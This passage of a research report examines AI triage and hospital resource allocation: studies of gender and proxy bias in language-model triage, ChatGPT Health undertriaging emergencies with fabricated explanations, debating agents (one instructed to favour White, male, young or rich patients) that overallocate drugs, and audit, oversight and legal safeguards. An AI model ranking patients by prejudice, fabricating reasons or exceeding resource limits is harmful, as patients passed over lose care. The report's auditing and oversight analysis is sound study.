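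In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5, which did no better. They used 500 cases and the same number of patient descriptions as before, plus a version with no description. GPT-5 gave several marginalised groups higher urgency but fewer advanced tests, so such a patient might see a doctor sooner but not get a scan. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, it recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41–73% of cases for comparable groups with the earlier GPT-4o.

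### How much of the change is chance?

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers have to measure how often this happens before they can attribute a difference in answers to how the patient was described.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five models to assign an Emergency Severity Index level to cases from a Boston emergency department. For each of 9,346 cases, they made a second version with the patient's gender and first name changed. Depending on the model, the two versions got different levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. The middle two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates and ratios.

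| Model | Level changed with gender | Woman ranked less urgent | Man ranked less urgent | Level changed with name, age and gender removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

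The last column is the most useful check on chance. Once the researchers removed the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should have been identical, so any difference in the answers was presumably random. Young and Matthews treat a rate above 5% as more than chance and conclude that all five models respond to gender. That seems right for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano, but the other three changed their answers about as often, or more often, with those details removed. The comparison is not exact, because removing the age may have made the models less certain and their answers more variable. DeepSeek's answers also varied in a separate check, where replacing a first name with another of the same gender changed 9.9% of them.

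The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. Suppose a model puts the male version of a case at level 2 with probability *m*, and otherwise at level 3. For the female version, the probability of level 2 is *f*. Then

$$P(\text{woman lower}) - P(\text{man lower}) = m(1-f) - f(1-m) = m - f$$

Random variation cancels out, leaving only the effect of gender. If the man's and woman's probabilities are both 90%, the answers differ in 18% of pairs but favour each gender equally often. If the woman's probability is 86%, the answers differ in 21% of pairs and favour the man 4 percentage points more often than the woman.

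DeepSeek has the clearest bias by this measure, with a gap of 4.4 points against women. Gemini's gap is 1.7 points in the same direction. Nemotron, which changed its answers most often, has a gap of 1.8 points against men. The gaps for the other two models are small enough to be due to chance.

A model's bias against women can be larger for a particular illness or age group than it is on average. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek ranked the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. Gemini was biased against women mainly among older patients, and slightly favoured women under 45.

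Instructions meant to make the models fairer or more careful had erratic effects. Telling Gemini to ignore demographics reduced its bias against women, but the same instruction had almost no effect on DeepSeek and made Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano change their answers about three or four times as often. When the researchers asked Gemini to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients at level 1, the highest priority, so a department couldn't use its ranking to ration doctors' time. Without that instruction, Gemini put only 1.6% of patients at level 1, whereas nurses had put 16.8% there.

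Random variation is easier to reduce than bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, ran every prompt 25 times. A hospital could also run each prompt several times and use the most common answer. That would make the ranking more consistent, but if the model usually ranked women with chest pain too low, repeating the prompt would make that error more frequent.

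### What a changed answer proves

Even a consistent difference can be justified when a patient's description includes clinically relevant information. A homeless patient may have nowhere to keep insulin cold or recover from an infection, so a nurse could reasonably treat the same symptoms as more dangerous. Giving poorer patients fewer scans is much harder to defend, because poorer people tend to have worse health, which would be a reason for more tests.

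*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* tests how indirect cues about patients affect the urgency levels that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini assigns. The study added one sentence at a time to each case, such as a statement that the patient had private insurance or was uninsured. About three-quarters of its 32 pairs of opposite statements produced significantly different urgency levels. In some pairs, both statements moved the level in the same direction, which suggests that the model responded to the topic rather than to the meaning.

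These cues were all meant to be irrelevant to urgency, but several are relevant. A good triage nurse would want to know that one patient had left hospital within the past two weeks and that another was afraid of a violent partner. The model also treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness, which is often reasonable. But White patients in the hospital's records came by ambulance more often than Black patients of the same urgency, so relying on this cue would favour White patients even though it is useful on average.

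Outcomes can help show whether a model's ranking reflects information or prejudice. Ranking women with chest pain below men with the same symptoms and vital signs could be accurate if the women really were at lower risk. Young and Matthews found that hospital admission rates for men and women whom DeepSeek placed at the same level differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This is only mildly reassuring, because moving about 4% of women down a level would hardly change the admission rate at any level, and doctors' admission decisions may also be biased.

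Models may also learn bias from triage records. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate triage decisions recorded at a French hospital. Swapping the patient's gender changed its answers in a consistent direction, and the researchers found a similar pattern with Boston data. They warn that this does not yet show how nurses treat patients at the bedside. To show that, researchers would need to have clinicians triage the cases again without knowing the patient's gender, or compare the decisions with outcomes.

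### Advice before the patient reaches the hospital

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public in January 2026. Its advice on whether to seek care affects who joins the hospital's queue. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 of its responses to 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, when the service was running on a version of GPT-5 mini.

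The study's most alarming result is that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). Those responses cover only two illnesses, and most of the errors come from one worrying asthma case. ChatGPT Health failed to send a patient with a severe asthma attack to the emergency department in 28 of 32 responses, and a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

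ChatGPT Health also made errors that would use up doctors' time. It told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to seek more care than they needed, usually a scheduled appointment, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, and the data are compatible with a true difference from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. Remarks from a friend or relative, such as "it's nothing serious", had a larger effect, raising the share of changed recommendations in borderline cases from 3% to 13%.

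According to DHInsights, OpenAI objected that the service is meant to ask follow-up questions over several messages. The test allowed one message and required one of four answers, so it couldn't credit advice such as "go to hospital if the inhaler doesn't work within an hour". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) used a different test and found ChatGPT Health 84.6% accurate, though 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. Its accuracy evidently depends heavily on the cases and the test format.

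UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when members of the public supplied the information. Some users left out symptoms or misunderstood the model's advice.

### Two agents divide the beds

Ranking patients one at a time leaves out the hardest part of rationing, deciding who goes without care. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) asked pairs of language-model agents to divide a hospital's resources among eight fictional patients. The standard version had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 nursing hours a week and limited amounts of two drugs.

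In each of 600 debates, two agents criticised each other's plans over three rounds, and then each submitted a final plan. The agents used two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. One agent received passages from a philosophical work, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, to guide its choices. The other was either neutral or had instructions to favour patients who were White, male, young or rich.

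The researchers scored each plan by the share of each patient's needs it met. The table gives the average score for the worst-served patient in each plan, for five of the six ethical frameworks tested.

| Guided agent's framework | Guided agent, with neutral partner | Neutral partner | Guided agent, with biased partner | Biased partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
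| Egalitarian | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Rawlsian | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Prioritarian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Care ethics | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The guided agents did better than their partners, but they did not follow their frameworks closely. Rawls's principle is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, so the Rawlsian agent should have the highest score here. It was beaten by the prioritarian agent, which was supposed to give worse-off patients extra weight but still consider everyone. The prioritarian agent also beat the utilitarian one on the study's utilitarian measure, by 5.54 to 5.17. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards prioritarian values, but the choice of passages may be a simpler explanation. In a published example, the search terms used to find passages for the utilitarian agent included "worst-off protection" and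 "relational care", which belong to rival theories.

The scoring also removes much of the scarcity. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount above zero, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twelve. In the study's sample group of eight patients, everyone could have some nursing and some of each drug they needed, and there were enough ventilators and surgical slots. Only intensive-care beds were short, with three beds for the five patients who needed one. An agent could have met 24 of the group's 26 needs and given the worst-served patient a score of 0.75.

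### Does fairness come from the debate?

Chaki and colleagues claim that debate can produce a fairer plan than either agent would alone, but their averages cover only the final plans, with a separate score for each agent. To test the claim, they would need to compare the final plans with the agents' first plans, or with plans made by one agent working alone.

The published example, which the researchers call a negative one, counts against the claim. A utilitarian agent began with a plan that stayed within every limit and met at least half of each patient's needs. After three rounds of debate, the worst-served patient had only a quarter of their needs met. The two final plans also allocated 50 and 53 units of a drug when only 45 were available.

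The debate influenced both kinds of agent. The biased agent had the same instructions throughout, yet its score for the worst-served patient ranged from 0.06 to 0.50 depending on its partner's framework. Every guided agent also scored lower with a biased partner than with a neutral one. A hospital that wanted fair allocations would do better to leave out the biased agent than to add another agent to debate it.

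The researchers attribute the agents' failure to agree on a fair plan to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The theorem is about combining several people's rankings into one. Suppose three doctors rank patients A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent order.

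Arrow proved that with at least three options, no method can always turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one person may always decide the group's ranking.

The theorem has little to do with the agents' mistakes. It applies to methods that use only the order of people's preferences. If the doctors could estimate each patient's benefit on a common scale, they could add up their estimates and get a consistent ranking. Chaki and colleagues' own scores are numbers of this kind. The agents also did not combine their rankings by any fixed rule, since each submitted its own plan. Nor does the theorem explain giving out 53 units of a drug from a stock of 45. Ordinary optimisation software would not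 do so, because it treats the supply as a hard limit.

### Matching a medic's values

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to align an algorithm with a particular person's values. It planned its In the Moment programme to last three and a half years, beginning with triage by small military units (DARPA, 2022). One aim was to develop a score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match a human's, which should predict whether people trust the algorithm.

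*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early method in which researchers listed values in the prompt, such as high fairness and low aversion to risk, and asked the model to choose between patients accordingly. *ALIGN* (2025), a later demonstration, includes a case in which a thief is more seriously injured than another patient. The same small model changes its choice of whom to treat first depending on how much weight the user gives to moral desert.

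McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They first measured four attributes of each participant, including how much the person favoured members of their own unit and how much they considered a patient's responsibility for what had happened. The participants then reviewed decisions by several AI systems, only some of which were set to match them.

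Participants choosing between a matched system and an unadjusted one delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. But the correlation between matching and trust was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Both results can hold because people may consistently prefer one system while trusting it only slightly more.

A British trial in October 2025 used the same methods, but Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives no results. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. That avoids prejudice against machines, but it means the trial can't show whether people would knowingly delegate to an AI.

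Matching software to staff values would be hard to justify in a hospital. A medic who favours his own unit would trust software that does the same, but a patient from another unit would have good reason not to. On a ward, a patient's place in the queue could depend on whose values the software had copied for that shift. Matching those values may make staff more willing to use a system, but the hospital still has to decide which values are acceptable. The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, aims to let AI make high-stakes decisions without human involvement, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the developers.

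### From a written case to a ward

Young and Matthews point out that their written cases leave out much of what a triage nurse notices, including how hard a patient is working to breathe, whether she can walk and what her companion says. They describe their work as a test of how models assign levels to text, not of triage.

Written cases also do not change during the assessment. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) includes a more realistic task, in which human participants watched a simulated patient's condition change and decided when they had seen enough to choose an urgency level. Real triage also involves waiting for more information, but the task still had only one patient, so taking longer to decide did not delay anyone else's care.

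An agent running a ward would make thousands of connected decisions. If it re-ranked the waiting room every ten minutes, random variation could move a borderline patient up and down the list even though her condition hadn't changed. If it gave away the last monitored bed at noon, it would have none for a sicker patient at two. After sending a nurse to a patient who then recovered, it might conclude that he had never needed the visit.

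A simulated hospital could test for these problems before any patient was at risk. New patients would keep arriving, untreated ones would get worse, and a bed or dose given to one patient would be unavailable to others. In Chaki and colleagues' debates, a plan only got a lower score for giving out more of a drug than the hospital had, but in this simulation the last patient on the list would not get the drug.

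## How can an allocation system be audited, and who answers for it?

An audit of an allocation system checks which patients received a bed, a visit or an hour of nursing, which went without, and what happened to both groups. Published audits of medical software mostly check how accurate its scores are. EU and US law covers triage software more clearly than software that allocates beds and shifts, so a hospital's own audit may be the main check on bed and shift software.

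### Auditing a bed-assignment agent

Suppose a hospital has an agent that assigns ward beds to minimise the hours patients wait in the emergency department. The auditors first list everyone who competes for those beds, because they can't detect harm to a group they leave out. The list includes emergency patients, patients ready to leave intensive care, patients due for surgery and patients whom smaller hospitals want to transfer.

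Next they write down what the agent minimises and compare it with what the hospital wants. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues recommend this comparison in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), along with an inventory of every algorithm an organisation uses and a named person to maintain the inventory. Here the hospital wants patients to reach suitable beds before the delay harms them. The agent minimises hours in the emergency department, a proxy that leaves out three of the four groups.

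The auditors also need a log of every assignment. It should list the free beds, everyone who was waiting, their scores, the patient chosen and the software version. If the log lists only the chosen patients, auditors might see that someone with a score of 7 got a bed, but not that someone with an 8 was still waiting. The extra lines take almost no storage. With 30 assignments a day and six patients competing for each, the log grows by about 66,000 lines a year.

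The auditors can then run the hospital's previous rule on the same queues. If the two rules choose the same patient nine times out of ten, clinicians need to review only the tenth of cases where they differ. This replay shows who would have got the bed under the old rule, but not whether that patient would have done better. It also works for only one decision at a time, because a different choice at noon would have changed the queue at one o'clock.

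To see the effect on everyone, the auditors compare waits before and after the agent's introduction. These figures are invented:

| Waiting for a ward bed | Patients a week | Average wait before | Average wait after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the emergency department | 100 | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| In intensive care, ready to leave | 20 | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| Before or after surgery | 40 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
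| In another hospital | 10 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

Emergency patients wait 38% less, but total waiting rises from 1,120 to 1,180 hours a week. The auditors should report the average and longest waits, and the deaths, readmissions and cancelled operations in each group. For each ward, they should also report how many admissions and discharges each nurse handled.

Ferzana suggests a summary measure, the benefit achieved divided by the most possible with perfect information. In the first section's example with two monitored beds, "highest risk first" prevented 22 deteriorations per hundred nights out of a possible 30, a ratio of 0.73. The ratio is useful for comparing two rules, but a hospital could score well on it while one ward got nothing.

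Auditors also have to compare groups of patients, such as those who speak different languages. *AI Triage in Primary Care* gives the example of a 5% limit on differences in sensitivity between groups, with any larger gap triggering a review. Such a limit is hard to apply when the groups are small. If the software's true sensitivity is 80% in two groups and each has 50 critically ill patients, a gap of five points or more will appear by chance about half the time. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 490 critically ill patients in each group. A small hospital could pool its data with others, and until then it should treat the result as inconclusive.

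When staff override the agent, the log should record who did it, why, and which patient lost the bed as a result. On a night shift, a short list of common reasons will probably get more answers than an empty text box. A low override rate could mean that the agent allocates well or that staff have no time to disagree with it. If overrides become rarer whenever the hospital is busy, lack of time is the likelier explanation.

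The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the agent off. Deaths are a poor trigger because they are rare. A ward that averages two deaths a month will have five or more by chance in about one month in 19. If the agent doubled the death rate, a trigger of five deaths would still miss the increase in most months. Waits give a faster signal, so the hospital could stop the agent if any group's average wait stayed 50% above its old level for three days. It would then need staff who still knew how to assign beds without the agent.

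### Published audits and the work they take

Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues describe a general audit method in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (2022). Auditors map the ways a system could fail, test for those failures, test the system on different groups of patients, and agree on remedies with the developer. Their example is diagnostic software that finds hip fractures on X-rays, so it doesn't cover patients competing for a resource.

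At Stanford, Jonathan Lu and colleagues (2022) audited two models that identify patients who may need to discuss end-of-life care. Both models were more likely to miss Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". The audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. Poor demographic data and lack of access to data were the main obstacles to doing such audits routinely. Stanford has since added a step that matters more for allocation, in which analysts simulate how much good a model would do given the staff available to act on it (Callahan and colleagues, 2024).

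No hospital appears to have published an audit of triage, bed allocation or staffing that covers all the patients competing for care. The Bradford evaluation and the analysis of TriageGO by race come closest, but each omits some of the patients who may have been disadvantaged.

Managers could reasonably object that audits take staff away from patients, who bear the burden if a ward nurse has to do the work. At the Stanford rate of about 58 hours per model, auditing 20 systems once would take a hospital about 1,150 hours, or two-thirds of a full-time post. A large hospital can staff that, but a small rural one might have to share an auditor with its neighbours.

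Hospitals can also audit some systems less thoroughly than others. A tool that forecasts next week's admissions needs only an occasional accuracy check, while an agent that assigns beds needs the full procedure. Software can log the data and do most of the calculations, leaving clinicians to review the cases where two rules conflict.

### Trials when patients share staff

An audit that compares the periods before and after a launch can't rule out other changes as the cause of any difference, so a hospital may want a randomised trial. Randomising individual patients gives the wrong answer if the patients share staff. Suppose a nurse can make ten visits a shift on a ward of 20 patients, and a visit cuts a patient's risk of deteriorating from 10% to 6%. Without software, she picks ten patients at random, and the average risk is 8%.

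Researchers now randomly choose ten of the 20 patients for a new alert system. It flags all ten, so the nurse visits only them.

| Trial design | Risk with alerts | Risk without alerts | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomise patients on the same ward | 6% | 10% | 4 points lower |
| Randomise whole wards, each with its own nurse | 8% | 8% | None |

In the first trial, the software would appear to cut risk by 40%, because the risk would be 6% for flagged patients and 10% for the rest. But the nurse would still make ten visits, and the average risk on the ward would still be 8%. Half of the four-point difference comes from a fall in risk for the flagged patients, and the other half comes from a rise in risk for the rest. If the hospital then extended the alerts to all 20 patients, the nurse could still visit only ten of them.

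Researchers can directly measure how much alerts for some patients harm others by randomly assigning wards to use alerts for none, half or all of their patients. If patients without alerts have a risk of 10% on the wards that use alerts for half, compared with 8% on the wards that use none, then alerts for other patients have raised their risk by 2 percentage points. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) used this kind of design to test help for young jobseekers in 235 areas of France, and found that those who got help gained partly at the expense of those who did not.

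Randomising wards does not fully solve the problem if the wards share float nurses, a rapid response team or intensive-care beds. Researchers can instead randomise hospitals, or turn the software on and off in randomly chosen periods and compare all the patients present in each. Alternating periods suit emergency departments, where most patients leave within hours. On wards, many patients are still there after the software is switched on or off. If a fifth of them leave each day, 64% of the original patients remain after two days and 21% after a week. Researchers would need periods of several weeks and might have to ignore data from the first week of each.

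These designs need many more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A trial with *n* patients, *m* on each ward, provides about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent patients, where *r* measures how similar patients on the same ward are. The CONCERN trial covered 60,893 stays on 74 units. If *r* were only 0.01, an assumed value, those stays would be worth about 6,600 independent ones. That is a high price, but a trial that randomised patients would measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Such designs are still rare in places. According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, researchers almost never use them in general practice.

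### Safeguards in the objective, and what they cost

A designer can build some protections into the software so that it can't trade them away for a small gain elsewhere. Let *b* be a patient's benefit from an hour of nursing and *x* the share of the hour that the patient gets. The software could choose

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,s}\ & \textstyle\sum_i b_i x_i - M\sum_i s_i \\
\text{subject to}\ & x_i + s_i \ge m && \text{(a floor for every patient)}\\
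& \text{load}_u \le L_u && \text{(a cap for every unit)}\\
& \text{wait}_i \le T && \text{(a maximum wait)}
\end{aligned}$$

and it must also stay within the nursing time available. The shortfall *s* is how far a patient's care falls below the floor *m*, and *M* is a large penalty for it. The formula needs *s* because a hospital can't always keep its promises. Twelve patients with a floor of ten minutes each need two hours, and a nurse with one hour can't provide them. Without *s*, the software would find no valid answer at all. With it, the software gets as close as it can and alerts a named person whenever *s* is above zero. The cap and the maximum wait need similar exceptions.

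Each protection has a drawback. In the earlier example with three patients and one spare hour, a 10-minute floor reduced the number of deaths prevented per hundred such hours from 12 to 10. A 15-minute floor would reduce it to 9.

A cap on a ward's load can force the hospital to put patients in beds meant for other specialties. In the study by Song and colleagues, this lengthened the rest of those patients' stays by 22.8%. If a cap diverts four patients who each have five days left, they use about 4.6 extra bed-days in total. The cap may still be worthwhile if an overloaded ward would have harmed more people.

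A maximum wait delays the most urgent patients. In the radiology example, where software flagged 20% of scans, the conservation law means any rule cutting the other patients' average wait by five minutes adds 20 minutes to the flagged patients' average. The software's penalty for breaking the limit must also keep growing as the patient waits. Otherwise the software has the same incentive as staff working to the four-hour target, to treat patients who are about to pass the limit and neglect those who already have.

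Escalation takes up the time of the person who gets the alert. If five cases a night each need ten minutes, a nurse in charge loses almost an hour. She also needs the authority to call in another nurse, open a bed or postpone an operation, because otherwise she can't fix the problem.

### How much a supervisor can correct

Human approval, which hospitals often present as the main safeguard, can fail because people tend to follow software even when it is wrong, known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

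*AI Triage in Primary Care* recommends giving staff a short list of the main reasons for the system's advice and some indication of how uncertain that advice is. This may help, but explanations do not reliably protect against bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model made the clinicians less accurate by about 11 percentage points, and showing them how the model had reached its answer did not significantly reduce that loss.

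Both studies tested diagnosis. Mistakes in allocation are probably harder to catch, because the supervisor has to know about the patients who were passed over as well as the one on the screen.

Time pressure makes this worse. Suppose an agent makes 60 assignments in a shift, three of them wrong, and a supervisor has half an hour to check them all. With 30 seconds for each, she corrects half of the wrong ones but also overturns 5% of the right ones. On average, she fixes 1.5 mistakes and adds 2.85, so the patients would have been better off without her review.

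She could instead spend the same half hour on the six closest decisions, at five minutes each. If those include two of the three mistakes and she catches 80% of them, about 1.6 mistakes remain, compared with 4.35 when she checked everything. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones by having experienced staff review a random sample of assignments afterwards, with no time limit.

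A supervisor can correct only one assignment at a time. If the system's objective leaves out intensive care, each decision may look sensible while intensive care patients wait longer and longer. Only an audit is likely to reveal this, so the people who review the audit need the authority to change the objective.

### What the law covers in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those for emergency triage. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A triage tool in an EU hospital therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules yet.

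According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems concern data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and registration. Hospitals that use a high-risk system will also have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, public hospitals must identify the groups of people it is likely to affect. Those groups should include the patients the system passes over, though the Act doesn't mention them.

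The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment and a person approves its decisions. The guidelines place software that schedules appointments or estimates healing times for bed management outside the triage category. A shift scheduler is high-risk if it ranks workers by behaviour, such as how often they decline shifts, but not if it uses only neutral criteria, such as availability and required qualifications.

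Some bed software could still count as high-risk, because the draft's example only estimates healing times and doesn't assign anyone a bed. The Commission also treats linked components, including agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a length-of-stay model that fed an agent ranking emergency patients would probably be covered.

A separate category covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services, including health care. The draft's examples include a system that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people. If dividing nursing hours among patients at home is high-risk, it is hard to see why dividing them among patients on a ward is not. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

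It is unclear when the rules will start to apply to triage tools that are also medical devices. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying the product rules and the list of high-risk uses at the same time, which would make the earlier date relevant. But one passage of the draft says the list applies only where the product rules do not, which points to August 2028. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under Article 111 of the Act, those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

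*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. Companies also lack guidance on how to comply. By October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated since its publication.

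*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the added cost for certain systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. The three departments that tested TriageGO had 91,244 visits in the six months after its launch, so even the higher figure would come to less than half a euro per visit. A small company with one or two hospitals as customers would find the cost much harder to absorb.

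In the US, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify tools might not cover a model like the one in the care-management study, which disadvantaged Black patients even though it didn't use race.

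A federal court has since struck down parts of the rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). In June, HHS (2026) announced that the rule's core protections remain in effect. It is less certain how actively the department will enforce them. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cites the department's reorganisation and its removal of online compliance resources as reasons for doubt.

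HHS has also narrowed a related protection, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Under the "disparate impact" approach, a policy could violate the ban by harming one racial group more than others, even if nobody intended it. A new rule ends the department's use of that approach, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). An audit that finds longer waits for Black patients may now carry less legal weight, which gives hospitals less reason to check for such gaps. It is unclear how far this change weakens the rule on decision tools.

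The HHS rule on decision tools applies only to tools for clinical decisions that affect patient care, so bed and staffing software mostly falls outside it. In explaining the rule, HHS listed patient scheduling, facilities management and staffing among the uses it does not cover. But an agent that decides which patient gets a monitored bed arguably makes a clinical decision, even if its vendor doesn't call it one.

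The FDA's powers have a similar gap. In 2016 Congress excluded software for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a medical device, and most bed and staffing products fit that description. Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided, among other things, that they can independently review the basis for its advice. A nurse with two minutes to make an urgent decision may not have time to do so, so triage tools and early warning systems are more likely than bed software to count as devices. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians.

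### Who answers for harm to a patient who was passed over

A US patient who sues for negligence usually has to prove that poor care more likely than not caused the harm. This is hardest for the sickest patients, although some states allow claims for a lost chance of survival. In the example of the spare nursing hour, patient A's risk of death is 40% without the hour and 35% with it. If A goes without and dies, the chance that the missing hour made the difference is only 5 in 40, or 12.5%. For patient C, whose risk falls from 10% to 3% with the hour, the chance is 70%. Either family would first have to learn that the nurse went to someone else, which may be recorded only in the audit log.

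In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from its maker if a defect injures them. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a scheduler that does what the hospital configured it to do may not be defective, even if the hospital set the required number of nurses too low.

Responsibility can also move from the vendor to the hospital. Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation may take on the developer's duties under the AI Act if it changes an AI tool's purpose. A hospital might do this without noticing, for example by using a deterioration score designed for alerts to decide which emergency patients get priority.

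A hospital can clarify responsibility by naming who answers for each part of the system before it goes live. The vendor should answer for the accuracy of the score, and the executive who approved the objective should answer for what it leaves out. A manager on each shift should have the power to stop the system. If nobody has agreed to these roles, the nurse who checked a bad allocation may well be blamed for it, even if they had only 30 seconds to check.
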